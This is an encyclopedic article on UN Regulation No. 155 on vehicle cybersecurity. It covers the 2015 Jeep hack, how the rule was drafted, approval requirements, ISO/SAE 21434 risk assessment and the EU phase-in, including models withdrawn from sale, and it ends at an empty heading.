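# UN Regulation No. 155: the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity

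## From hacked cars to a binding UN rule, 2015 to January 2021

UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) is an international rule on the cybersecurity of road vehicles. In countries where it is compulsory, a manufacturer may sell a new model only after a public authority has checked both the vehicle and how the company manages cyber risk. The company's processes, responsibilities and governance for handling that risk make up its cybersecurity management system (CSMS). The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, adopted the rule in June 2020, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021.

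The rule concerns the small computers inside vehicles, called electronic control units (ECUs). Each ECU runs one or more functions, from steering, airbags and braking to the lights and the entertainment console, according to Scientific American's 2015 article *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. ECUs exchange messages over an internal network, the controller area network (CAN), and much of car hacking consists of getting a false message onto it. In a press release carried by Newsfile, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts WP.29, said that a car in 2020 contained up to 150 ECUs and about 100 million lines of code.

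UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the text as consolidated in January 2025, covers vehicles with at least one electronic control unit (ECU). All modern cars meet this condition, but a simple trailer may not. The 2020 version excluded motorcycles and covered light four-wheelers only if they had automated driving.

### Type approval and the 1958 Agreement

Type approval is official permission, given before sale, for a vehicle design that meets the applicable rules. The manufacturer applies to a national approval authority. The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it (a technical service), studies the documents and tests a sample vehicle. If the design passes, every vehicle built to it carries an approval mark, without each one being tested. The mark is a circle around the letter E and the number of the approving country, followed by the regulation number and the approval number.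 Under R155, vehicles belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential electronic architecture and external interfaces.

A manufacturer that needed a separate approval in every country would pay for the same tests dozens of times. Under the 1958 Agreement, a UN treaty, countries that apply the same regulation accept one another's approvals under it. United Nations (2021) lists both Germany and Japan as applying R155 from its first day, so a vehicle type with a German R155 approval does not need a Japanese one.

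Applying a regulation in this sense does not make it compulsory. Writing for OICA, the carmakers' international association, Zastrow (2021) said in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* that entry into force only makes the legal act available. Each party then decides whether to require it, and from what date.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a design before it goes on sale. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate afterwards and oversee recalls. The United States takes part in WP.29 through a parallel treaty, the 1998 Agreement, which accommodates countries without type approval. R155 would therefore never apply directly in the United States, where the largest car-hacking scare of the decade took place.

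### The Jeep

According to *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015), teams from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego stopped a car's engine in 2010 by sending false messages over its internal network, the CAN. Critics replied that someone with physical access to a car could just as well cut a cable. A year later the same teams gained access remotely by three separate routes, but they did not name the car or document the attacks in detail.

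Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, and Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, next published full instructions for attacks on a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. These attacks required a cable. Toyota replied that the industry's concern was remote hacking, and that it believed its systems were "robust and secure" against it. Miller told Scientific American that "since the manufacturers blew us off", the pair decided to show that they could hack a car remotely. They compared the architecture of many vehicles and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, partly because its radio was connected to both of the car's CAN networks.

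The attack ran in stages:

1. Over the Sprint mobile network, the researchers reached a service on the Jeep's Uconnect radio and touchscreen that the manufacturer had left open to outside connections.
2. Through that service they ran their own code on the radio's main chip. This already gave them the air conditioning, the radio volume, the display and the car's GPS position.
3. The main chip could not itself send CAN messages, so they used it to rewrite the software of a second chip that could.
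4. From there they sent messages to other ECUs, including those for the brakes and steering.

*Wired* reporter Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep while the two hackers sat in a basement miles away. Costa-Roberts (2015) reported for PBS, in *Fiat Chrysler announces recall after hackers gain control of moving car*, that they disabled its transmission and could, in some circumstances, cripple the brakes and control the steering.

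The attacks had limits. Most ECUs ignored the more powerful diagnostic commands above roughly 5 to 10 miles per hour, and at the time of the *Wired* article the pair could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse. When they forged messages from the collision-prevention system, the Jeep's brake unit detected the conflict with the genuine messages and switched the feature off, whereas the Prius had acted on whichever message came more often.

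*Wired* published its story on 21 July 2015. Three days later Fiat Chrysler announced a recall, which covered 1,416,903 vehicles according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017). In that report, the company stressed that the exploit had required extensive knowledge, a long time and physical access to a vehicle. Valasek and Miller wrote that the attack needed no physical contact and would work anywhere in the United States. The two accounts are consistent, because the researchers needed physical access to a Jeep to develop the attack but not to the vehicle being attacked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened an inquiry into the recall, recorded no complaints, crashes or injuries, and listed the researchers' demonstration as the only incident.

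This made voluntary guidance look insufficient mostly because of how the flaw was found and handled. Outsiders found it in cars already on the road. They told Fiat Chrysler about the vulnerable service in October 2014 and reported in May 2015 that it could be reached over the mobile network. A software update followed on 16 July, but owners had to install it from a USB drive or visit a dealer. The quickest protection came from the mobile operator, which blocked the connection. Fiat Chrysler would not concede that the flaw was a legal "defect" and called the recall a measure in its customers' interest.

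*Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, called fixing flaws as they turn up "necessary but insufficient". It advised manufacturers to plan for skilled, well-funded attackers and to keep safety-critical systems separate from the radio. The advice was sound, but manufacturers did not have to follow it. Two US senators introduced a bill for binding national standards the same month. Five years later, the law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, could still cite only best practices in the United States.

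It is harder to establish how much the Jeep hack influenced the diplomats in Geneva. Telematics Wire's *New UN Automotive Regulations Target Cybersecurity, Software Updates* describes it as the moment that forced carmakers to invest in security, which is plausible. But WP.29's first product, in March 2017, was more voluntary guidance, a guideline on cybersecurity and data protection annexed to its general resolution on vehicle construction.

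### Drafting: why the rule audits processes

By then a second effort was under way, through a task force on cybersecurity and over-the-air (wireless) software updates that WP.29 had set up in December 2016 (Niikuni and Himeno, 2019, *Summary of Discussions on Vehicle Cybersecurity and Software Updates*). Its co-chairs were Tetsuya Niikuni of Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory and, according to Shields (2017), in *Overview of the UN Task Force on Cyber Security and OTA Issues*, Darren Handley of the British transport ministry. OICA supplied the secretary, and by 2021 the United States had also become a co-chair. From 2018 the task force reported to GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated, autonomous and connected vehicles, which prepares texts for WP.29 to vote on.

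The task force's main decision was to have authorities certify a manufacturer's processes. Most vehicle rules set a figure and a test. R157, the rule on automated lane keeping that WP.29 adopted on the same day as R155, requires a gap of at least 26.7 metres to the vehicle ahead at 60 km/h and sensors with a forward range of at least 46 metres. Such figures stay valid because the physics of stopping a car does not change, but attack methods do change, so a fixed list of technical tests would soon be out of date. Niikuni and Himeno give this as the reason for the design, since authorities can check whether a company follows sound processes without anyone having to keep rewriting the regulation to match the technology. Their second reason is that if a rule named a particular encryption algorithm, for example, attackers would know what to target.

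In June 2019 Handley, the British co-chair, offered GRVA a "systems-based approach to security management". He said the draft did not aim to specify technical solutions, prevent every kind of incident or list all risks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Overview of the recommendations on cyber security* (2019). R155 also requires the authority or its technical service to test a vehicle of the type, by sampling and with the emphasis on high risks, to check whether the manufacturer has built in the measures it documented.

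This flexibility makes approval depend on judgement. Handley, in *Cyber Security and the work of a UNECE task force*, told an audience that the regulation would rest on a "subjective assessment by an authority". In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains that manufacturers submit their management systems and auditors interview the people involved. Two careful auditors can disagree about a process, but not about a distance such as 26.7 metres. Under the 1958 Agreement, every other party must accept the first party's decision. The European Commission's expert raised this problem in June 2019 and asked for pass/fail criteria that would also cover audits.

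Japan had wanted GRVA to adopt the draft in early 2019. GRVA held back and asked for a test phase first, in which manufacturers with about 70 per cent of global sales took part. The task force reported in September 2019 that the draft worked, a verdict that came from the people who had written it. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Recommendation on Cyber Security* (2018) also show what the test phase could not settle:

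- **How long a manufacturer must support a vehicle.** Germany wanted lifetime provisions and Spain worried about the lack of any guarantee over the whole life cycle. The task force found no consensus on support after production ends, and the British co-chair said that existing national rules would apply.
- **Who else may reach a car's data and systems**, an issue that independent repairers pressed and that OICA considered no matter for a cybersecurity rule.
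- **A version for self-certifying countries.** The American expert asked repeatedly for technical requirements that could serve the 1998 Agreement as well. No country offered to sponsor one.

The last obstacle was trust between authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA sent the draft to WP.29 in March 2020 without four paragraphs that members could not agree on. In the current regulation, the paragraphs with those numbers require authorities to employ people with cybersecurity skills and to share their assessment methods with one another at least 14 days before first granting an approval using those methods. Other authorities can then comment. This makes a lenient authority easier to spot, but it does not set the common pass mark that the Commission's expert had asked for.

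### The adoption of R155, R156 and R157

WP.29 adopted R155 on 24 June 2020. Of the 43 parties present, 42 voted in favour and one abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29 also adopted two companion rules at the same session, and all three work together.

R156 covers software updates. A manufacturer that finds a security hole in cars it has already sold has to change their software, and the change can alter something that an authority has approved, such as the steering. R156 therefore requires a management system for updates, much as R155 does for security, so that a car's software still matches its type approval. It also gives a legal basis to over-the-air updates, which avoid the need to post USB drives to customers, as Fiat Chrysler had to do in 2015.

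R157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without the driver. At first it applied only to passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It contains almost no cybersecurity requirements of its own. Paragraph 9.1 of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) states that attacks must not impair the system, and that the manufacturer shall demonstrate the effectiveness of its security "by compliance with UN Regulation No. 155". Paragraph 9.2 refers to R156 in the same way for systems that permit updates. Approval under R157 depends on meeting paragraph 9, so a company that wanted to sell automated lane keeping had to satisfy R155 at once, whatever date its country had set for ordinary cars. According to Zastrow, Japan went further and made R155 and R156 mandatory for highly automated vehicles from 2020.

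UNECE called R155 and R156 the "first ever internationally harmonized and binding norms" in their field, and Covington's lawyers agreed that they were the first binding ones. UNECE expected broad adoption around the world, and pointed out that the EU, Japan and South Korea together built some 32 million vehicles in 2018, just over a third of global production. That figure slightly overstates the rule's reach, since South Korea planned to begin with a national guideline, but it also omits manufacturers elsewhere that must comply in order to export to these markets. UNECE's promise of "clear performance and audit requirements" is harder to reconcile with Handley's "subjective assessment", because the rules include audit requirements but largely leave each authority to judge the level of performance.

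François Guichard, the secretary of GRVA, described the aim more modestly in Connected Automated Driving's *New rules for connected cars manufactures* (2020), saying manufacturers would be "ready to take action and respond" if hackers got into a customer's car. In the same article, Jocelyn Delatre of the European carmakers' association called the rule "rather stringent". All three regulations entered into force on 22 January 2021, about eighteen months before the first compulsory dates for ordinary cars in the EU and Japan.

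## What a manufacturer must prove, and how ISO/SAE 21434 helps

A manufacturer preparing for those dates first had to obtain a certificate of compliance for its CSMS from an approval authority, and then an approval for each vehicle type. In UNECE's consolidated text of January 2025, paragraphs 6 and 7.2 cover the certificate, and paragraphs 5 and 7.3 cover the approval.

### The certificate for the management system

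To apply, the manufacturer submits documents describing its CSMS and a signed declaration that it has the necessary processes and will maintain them. It must also demonstrate those processes to the authority or its technical service. R155 lists eight processes: managing cybersecurity within the organisation, identifying risks to vehicle types, assessing and treating those risks, verifying that the treatment is appropriate, testing vehicle types, keeping the risk assessment current, monitoring for attacks and responding to them, and providing data for analysing attacks.

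The CSMS must apply to three phases of a vehicle type's life. The development phase runs until approval, and the production phase lasts as long as the company builds the type. The post-production phase ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation, which could take decades for a popular car. But R155 does not specify how many years the manufacturer must supply security updates. WP.29's interpretation document for assessors allows a CSMS to include procedures for ending support, which may involve disconnecting non-mandatory functions. Italy's transport ministry restated this guidance in its July 2022 assessment criteria.

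The manufacturer must monitor vehicles continually, including cars that customers already drive. It must be able to detect threats and attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers, "particularly with respect to consent". R155 does not explain how to monitor the car of an owner who refuses consent.

When a threat requires a response, the manufacturer must mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe", which R155 does not define in days. Under the interpretation document, the manufacturer classifies the threat, sets its own deadline for that class and must be able to justify the deadline. Fiat Chrysler took about nine months to release a fix after the researchers first told it about the vulnerable service in the Jeep. Under R155 the company would have had to set and justify a deadline, but the auditor would still have had to judge whether nine months was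 reasonable.

Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under R155, as the Vehicle Certification Agency points out, so they must also answer for their suppliers. They do this largely through contracts. According to the interpretation document, a manufacturer may struggle to impose binding requirements beyond Tier 2 (the suppliers of its direct suppliers). A supplier with several customers may also face several sets of requirements, because each manufacturer writes its own.

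The certificate is valid for at most three years. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, and confirm that its protective measures still work. The authority checks the report and can order the manufacturer to fix any measures that no longer work. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, it may withdraw the certificate. R155 treats the loss or expiry of a certificate as a modification of the approvals that relied on it, and the authority may then withdraw those approvals too.

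Under the Italian ministry's criteria, two or three assessors spend up to five days on site and score each requirement 2, 1 or 0. A manufacturer fails if it scores any zeros. Without zeros, it passes with an average of at least 1.7, while an average between 1.4 and 1.7 leads to corrective work and a second audit. Signs of failure include treating risk assessment as a "one-off" and assuming that a system is secure because nobody has yet found a problem with it. The scoring makes Italian decisions more predictable, but it does not bind authorities in other countries.

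### Approval of the vehicle type

Once a manufacturer has a valid certificate, it can apply for approval of a particular design. It must identify the critical elements of the vehicle type and carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" covering those elements, their interactions and any external systems, such as its own servers. A legacy clause eases some of the requirements for older designs.

The manufacturer must then protect the vehicle against the risks it has found, using "proportionate" mitigations. The interpretation document accepts that a negligible risk may need no mitigation, if the manufacturer can justify rating it negligible.

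Before approval, the manufacturer must also test whether its measures work. If the vehicle has a dedicated environment for aftermarket software, such as third-party apps, the manufacturer must secure it. Cryptographic modules should follow consensus standards, and the manufacturer must justify any that do not.

Paragraph 7.3.7 separately requires the manufacturer to implement measures that detect and prevent attacks on vehicles in use, support the manufacturer's monitoring, and provide data for the forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks. The data might come from a log that overwrites its oldest entries. Under the interpretation document, the measures can be in the car, the manufacturer's servers or the mobile network, where the operator blocked the attack on the Jeep in 2015.

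To test a sample vehicle, the Italian technical service selects some of the tests that the manufacturer has already run and repeats them under its own supervision, allowing at most two days. Repeating these tests can confirm that a documented measure exists and works as described, but is much less likely to reveal a flaw that the manufacturer missed, such as the Jeep's.

The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has failed to meet any requirement of paragraph 7.3. R155 singles out four failures:

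- The risk assessment was not exhaustive, for example because it skipped some of the threats listed in Annex 5.
- The manufacturer did not protect the vehicle against risks it had identified, or left out proportionate mitigations.
- It did not secure an environment for aftermarket software.
- It did not test its security measures sufficiently before approval.

The authority must also refuse approval if it has received too little information to judge. These provisions depend heavily on the words "exhaustive", "proportionate" and "sufficient", which R155 does not define.

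### Annex 5 and the "70 vulnerabilities"

The certificate of compliance covers the manufacturer's processes, and the type approval covers a design. No certificate confirms that a car is "protected against 70 vulnerabilities", although Autocar's *Cybersecurity regulations* (May 2024) said every new car sold in the EU would need one. The number appears to come from Annex 5, which lists things to consider.

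Part A of the annex groups threats under 30 headings, with 67 numbered examples of vulnerabilities or attack methods. Part C mentions three more, on the loss of data, which may explain the figure of 70. The examples vary greatly in scope. One describes using a magnet to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox. Another, number 28.1, is "software bugs", and no authority could certify that a car is protected against those.

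R155 requires the risk assessment to consider every threat in Part A, along with any other relevant risk. The manufacturer may conclude that a threat is irrelevant to its vehicle or that the risk is negligible. For instance, example 17.1, which concerns corrupted applications, poses little risk to a car without third-party apps.

Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C lists those for things outside it, such as servers. Together they contain 23 different measures, numbered M1 to M24 with M17 missing. The manufacturer must implement each measure that is relevant to a risk it has identified, or find another appropriate one if the listed measure is insufficient. Most entries are short and general. For example, M10 requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, but does not specify how.

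Some of the mitigations in Annex 5 are weaker than others. The Jeep researchers reached the brakes by sending malicious messages on the internal network, and for such messages M15 states only that detection measures "should be considered". Example 29.1, a superfluous internet port left open, fits the Jeep more closely. If a manufacturer had followed Annex 5 in 2014, it would have had to consider both parts of that attack, though following the annex alone would not have revealed the open port.

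### What the standard supports and what it leaves open

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, is a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the engineering association SAE International. It appeared in August 2021, fourteen months after WP.29 adopted R155. R155 does not require manufacturers to follow the standard. The consolidated text names it once, as one of three examples in a footnote on what the staff of approval authorities should know, although *A Comparative Analysis of UNECE WP.29 R155 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, 2022) states that R155 refers to it in several places.

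For most requirements, the regulation's interpretation document identifies clauses of ISO/SAE 21434 that a manufacturer may use as evidence. WP.29 endorsed a first version in November 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Interpretation Documents for UN Regulation No. 155* (2021), and updated it in June 2022 to match the published standard, as a later GlobalAutoRegs record shows. The Italian criteria likewise do not require certification to any standard. A manufacturer could still obtain approval without using ISO/SAE 21434, but it would have to persuade the assessors with other evidence.

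| R155 requirement | Support in ISO/SAE 21434 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and processes | Clauses 5, 6 and 8 | How mature the processes must be |
| Risk assessment and treatment | Clauses 9 and 15 | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Testing | Clauses 10 and 11 | How much testing is sufficient |
| Monitoring and response | Clauses 7, 8 and 13 | How long a "reasonable timeframe" is |
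| Suppliers | Clauses 6 and 7 | How to bind companies beyond Tier 2 |
| Attack detection and forensic data | Clause 8 | Which attacks to detect, how reliably, and what to log |
| Cryptography | None cited | How to justify a non-standard module |

The standard helps most with risk assessment, for which it sets out a full method, and least with detection. For paragraph 7.3.7, the interpretation document cites only the parts of clause 8 on sources of security information and on vulnerability analysis. Those parts help a company learn about attacks but do not specify what a car should be able to detect.

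Costantino and colleagues argue that the main gap is that neither the regulation nor the standard sets thresholds. They imagine two manufacturers assessing the same tyre-pressure monitor, which sends its readings by radio. Manufacturer A considers forged and altered messages, rates the risk as minor and adds a modest protection. Manufacturer B also considers eavesdropping, rates the risk as major and adds a further security module. In their view, both comply with the standard and would probably get approval, although B's monitor is better protected.

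The example is invented and slightly overstates the problem. Annex 5 lists interception of information as example 7.1, so an authority would have to refuse Manufacturer A if A had not considered eavesdropping at all. But A could consider it, call the risk negligible and change nothing, and neither the regulation nor ISO/SAE 21434 contains a number that would prove A wrong. *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (2024), a paper from SAE International, likewise finds no uniform product-level assessment criteria, even though countries recognise one another's approvals as if such criteria existed.

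### A forged update, step by step

The method in clause 15 is a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Threat 12.1 in Annex 5, the compromise of over-the-air updates, is an example of a threat it can assess. Suppose an ECU that controls the brakes accepts wireless updates without checking who made them. The ratings below are illustrative. The feasibility scores come from *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), which takes them from the standard's example tables.

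1. The asset is the ECU's software, and the threat is a loss of its integrity. A forged update could disable the brakes at speed. The standard rates harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy on a scale of negligible, moderate, major and severe. Here the harm to safety is severe.
2. The attack path runs from the attacker's forged file, through the update channel, to an ECU that installs it.
3. Feasibility depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose the attack takes up to a week (1 point), a proficient attacker (3), public information (0), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and standard equipment (0). The total is 8. A low total means an easy attack, so feasibility is high.
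4. The risk value runs from 1 to 5. One illustrative formula in the standard is R = 1 + impact × feasibility. For a severe impact and high feasibility the product is 4, so R = 1 + 4 = 5, the maximum.
5. The manufacturer can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. Avoiding it would mean giving up wireless updates for the brakes. The manufacturer chooses to reduce it with mitigation M16, which states only that "secure software update procedures shall be employed". It therefore adds digital signatures, so that the ECU installs only software signed with the manufacturer's secret key, and keeps that key in secure storage, as M11 requires.
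6. The manufacturer then rates what remains. Suppose the attack now takes up to a month (4), an expert (6) and confidential information (7), with the same window (4) and equipment (0). The total is 21, so feasibility is low. The product falls to 2, and R = 1 + 2 = 3.

The signature makes the attack harder, but the impact is still severe because a successful attack could still make the brakes fail. According to the interpretation document, whether a risk value of 3 is acceptable depends on the manufacturer's own stated risk tolerance. If the manufacturer retains the risk based on certain assumptions, the standard requires it to record its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor.

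The result depends on choices the standard leaves to the manufacturer. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains that when several attack paths lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the most feasible one. If a thief with a cable could still load unsigned software through the diagnostic port, feasibility might stay high, and signing wireless updates would not lower the overall rating.

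The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, either. Adding up points is one of three example approaches. Another is based only on whether the attacker works over a network, from nearby, locally or with physical access. Under that approach the signatures would not change the rating, because a forged wireless update still arrives over the network. The same security measure could therefore reduce the risk from 5 to 3 under one approach and leave it at 5 under the other, so an assessor needs to see the assumptions behind the final number as well.

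A real vehicle needs many such analyses, and the manufacturer must keep them current as software and threats change. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that analysts still do most of this work by hand. Their system, DefenseWeaver, uses large language models to map possible attack paths through individual components. In four automotive projects, it found 11 critical paths. The team confirmed them by trying the attacks, and the companies then fixed them. This suggests that automation can find real problems, but it does not determine how much risk a manufacturer may accept.

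### Attacks that the monitors miss

The risk formula has no term for whether anyone would notice the attack. Ud din and Ahmed, of Ohio State University, tested how much this matters by simulating a small electric vehicle with automatic lane keeping, travelling at 20 km/h. Their attacker already had access to the internal network and could falsify one measurement, the car's position in its lane. Using only recordings of normal driving, the attacker kept the false values plausible enough to pass as genuine.

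The car went as much as 1.25 metres off course, and 0.9 metres was enough to leave the lane. It was outside the lane for 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds under attack. Seven anomaly monitors were each set to raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time in normal driving, and none raised an alarm more than 2.4 per cent of the time during the attack. For four cruder attacks, such as sending random values or blocking the measurement, the best monitor raised an alarm between 66 and 100 per cent of the time.

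The ordinary TARA calculation gave the stealthy attack and all four crude ones the same risk value, 5. The researchers propose multiplying impact and feasibility by a third factor, the share of the attack that the best monitor misses. The stealthy attack then scores 4.91, and the crude ones score between 1.00 and 2.35.

The objection to the ordinary score is sound, but the proposed replacement is also flawed because it treats a detected attack as largely harmless. In the same simulation, the crude attacks pushed the car between 1 and 64 metres off course even though the monitors flagged them. An alarm reduces the harm only if the car or the driver can respond in time. The results also come from one simulated vehicle whose internal network did not authenticate messages, and a car with message authentication would be harder to attack in this way.

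A manufacturer that rated both kinds of attack at 5 would still have to meet the separate duty in paragraph 7.3.7 of R155 to detect and prevent attacks. This partly answers the objection, because detection counts towards approval even though the formula omits it. But R155 sets no minimum detection rate and does not specify which attacks manufacturers must use to test their monitors. A monitor that catches random values but misses the stealthy attack could therefore look adequate in an approval file.

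The duty to keep reviewing security measures may matter more here. The CSMS must include a process for assessing whether existing measures remain effective against new threats, and a published attack that evades seven monitors is such a threat. A manufacturer that uses similar monitors should now be testing them against the attack, and it must confirm to the authority in its yearly report that they still work.

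## The phase-in and the models withdrawn from sale, 2022 to 2024

The EU committed itself to compulsory vehicle cybersecurity rules before R155 existed. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, a general safety law for vehicles, dates from November 2019, seven months before WP.29 voted on R155. Its recitals call for UN rules on cybersecurity to apply "on a mandatory basis as soon as possible" once they are in force. Annex II, a table of requirements and dates, includes a row for the protection of vehicles against cyberattacks, which named no UN regulation in the original version. An amending act of 2022 listed R155 among the UN rules that are compulsory in the EU.

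### The dates

From 6 July 2022, national authorities had to refuse EU type approval to any new type of car, van, truck or bus that did not comply with R155. From 7 July 2024, they also had to refuse to register any new vehicle of these kinds that did not comply, however old its design. Until then, manufacturers could keep selling older models under their existing approvals. Cars already on the road were unaffected. Annex II sets no date for trailers, although R155 covers those with an ECU. CAR magazine's *Cybersecurity and car thefts* (2024) puts the possible fine at €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.

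The press often gives the second date as 1 July 2024, as CAR magazine and Autocar did. That date comes from R155, which uses it to determine which approvals qualify for the legacy clause. It did not prohibit any car sales. Because it fell six days before the EU deadline, a manufacturer that first obtained R155 approval for an old design on 3 July would have met the deadline but missed the clause's easier terms.

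Manufacturers of small series and of special-purpose vehicles, such as ambulances and motor caravans, got two more years. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the rule has applied to their new types since July 2024 and to their existing types since 7 July 2026.

| Market | New types | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| EU, small series and special-purpose | July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
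| Japan, vehicles with over-the-air updates | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Japan, other vehicles | January 2024 | May 2026 |
| South Korea (national law) | August 2025 | August 2027 |
| Great Britain | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2027 |

The Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) confirms the June 2026 date for Great Britain. The Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* (2025) gives a later date, 1 June 2028, for vehicles that a second company completes, such as a motorhome built on a van. Manufacturers that already hold R155 approvals for other markets can add them to their British approvals, so for many the change is mostly paperwork. China is not a party to the 1958 Agreement and wrote its own compulsory standard, GB 44495-2024. It applies to new types from January 2026 and to existing ones from January 2028.

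### The legacy clause

The 2024 deadline applied to cars that engineers had designed long before anyone asked for a CSMS, and a company cannot go back and develop a car under a process it did not have. R155 therefore eases two requirements for cars, vans, trucks, buses and trailers whose approval an authority first issued before 1 July 2024:

- **Development under a CSMS (paragraph 7.3.1).** If the manufacturer can demonstrate that it could not have developed the type in compliance with the CSMS, it may show instead that it "adequately considered" cybersecurity during development.
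- **Listed mitigations (paragraph 7.3.4).** If a mitigation in Annex 5 is technically not feasible, the manufacturer must use another appropriate one, and must give the authority its assessment of why the listed one would not work.

The clause lets a manufacturer swap one protection for another, but not leave an identified risk without any. Paragraph 3.2.3 requires a certificate of compliance with every application, even for an old design, so the company still needed a working CSMS. The design itself still needed an exhaustive risk assessment (which the manufacturer could carry out retrospectively), sufficient testing, and measures to detect attacks and supply forensic data. Those measures could be awkward for a car whose ECUs have little spare memory or computing power.

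The 2020 text was unclear about what would happen when a manufacturer changed an old model after 1 July 2024. A facelift, for instance, may require an extension of the existing approval. Supplement 1, a 2022 amendment, settled this by applying the easier terms to "each extension" as well. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 37 of the 39 parties present voted for it and two abstained. R155 sets no end date for these terms, so a design that qualified in time can keep them for as long as the authority keeps extending the approval.

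### The models that left the market

Some manufacturers stopped selling older models in the EU instead. *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* (Kaufmann, Deutsche Welle, 2024) reported that Volkswagen, Porsche, Audi, Renault and Smart were dropping cars. *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* (Hogg, Fortune, 2024) suggested that this would help Chinese rivals such as BYD. In July 2024, analysts at S&P Global Mobility checked nine models that the press had linked to R155 and concluded that the rule had specifically affected five.

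| Maker and model | Launch of this generation | Left EU sale | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Up | 2011 | By July 2024 | New electronic architecture "too expensive" |
| Volkswagen Transporter T6.1 | 2019 | By July 2024 | Investment too high for a van near the end of its life |
| Porsche Macan (petrol) | 2014 | Early 2024 | EU cybersecurity rules |
| Porsche 718 Boxster and Cayman | 2016 | By July 2024 | EU cybersecurity rules |
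| Audi R8 | 2015 | By July 2024 | R155, according to S&P Global Mobility |
| Audi TT | 2014 | By July 2024 | R155, according to S&P Global Mobility |
| Renault Zoe | 2012 | 2024 | Cybersecurity (CAR magazine) or other safety rules (Autocar) |
| Smart EQ Fortwo | 2014 | 2024 | Cybersecurity standards, according to Kaufmann, who does not name the model |

S&P Global Mobility also wrote that the Macan was the only vehicle "officially retired" because of R155. That seems too strict, since Volkswagen managers had publicly blamed the rule three months earlier.

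### Did the rule kill these cars?

R155 was only part of the reason Volkswagen withdrew the Up and the T6.1 van. The Up was already about twelve years old, and Thomas Schäfer, the head of the Volkswagen brand, said that keeping it would have required a completely new electronic architecture. Volkswagen was going to drop the T6.1 anyway, though R155 helped to set the date. Wiebke Fastenrath, of the company's commercial vehicles division, told Kaufmann that Volkswagen had not made the investment in the van because of its "short remaining lifespan", especially as its successors were already on sale.

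The Zoe is harder to judge. Under the general safety law, 7 July 2024 was also the deadline for fitting new cars with features including intelligent speed assistance, drowsiness warnings, reversing detection and crash data recorders. Autocar blames these requirements for the car's early retirement, while CAR magazine blames the electronic architecture that cybersecurity would have required. Both could be right, because updating the 2012 design would have meant paying for everything at once. The same problem affects the other models to some extent, so any count of cars "lost to R155" is unreliable.

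The case is strongest for Porsche. The company kept building the petrol 718 and Macan for other markets, which suggests that it still considered them worth selling. It ended production of the 718 in October 2025, about fifteen months after the EU deadline. Porsche's finance chief, Jochen Breckner, said that production of the petrol Macan would continue "well into 2026", according to Carscoops. R155 therefore seems to have ended EU sales of these cars one to two years early.

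The legacy clause, paragraph 7.3.1, did not keep these models on sale. A Porsche spokesman told Autocar that the company could not have followed the required processes because they were "not then known and applicable" when it developed the 718. He added that this did not make the cars insecure. But paragraph 7.3.1 covers this situation, so the missing processes cannot have been a sufficient reason for the withdrawal. Either another requirement was too hard to meet, perhaps the one on detecting attacks, or Porsche decided that the work was not worth the money. Its public statements do not make clear which.

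The published cost figures do not settle the question either. S&P Global Mobility estimated that compliance could "easily exceed $1 million" for an existing small car with few features, which is little for a carmaker. Porsche delivered 38,961 petrol Macans in 2025, when it could no longer offer them in the EU. Across that many cars, even $10 million would come to about $260 each. If Schäfer was right that an old car needs a whole new architecture, the true cost must be many times higher than $1 million. Otherwise, manufacturers must have expected very few further sales or hoped that customers would move to newer models, such as the electric Macan.

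Other old designs stayed on sale. Mercedes-Benz told Kaufmann that the rules had "no impact on our portfolio" and that all its architectures met the requirements. S&P Global Mobility expected manufacturers to pay for retrofitting high-volume platforms they planned to keep for several years, including some that had entered production before 2016. R155 made it more expensive to keep selling an old design, and manufacturers paid where they expected enough further sales. On the present evidence, it brought forward the end of several models that had limited futures, and it affected the petrol Porsches most.

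### Porsche's sales afterwards

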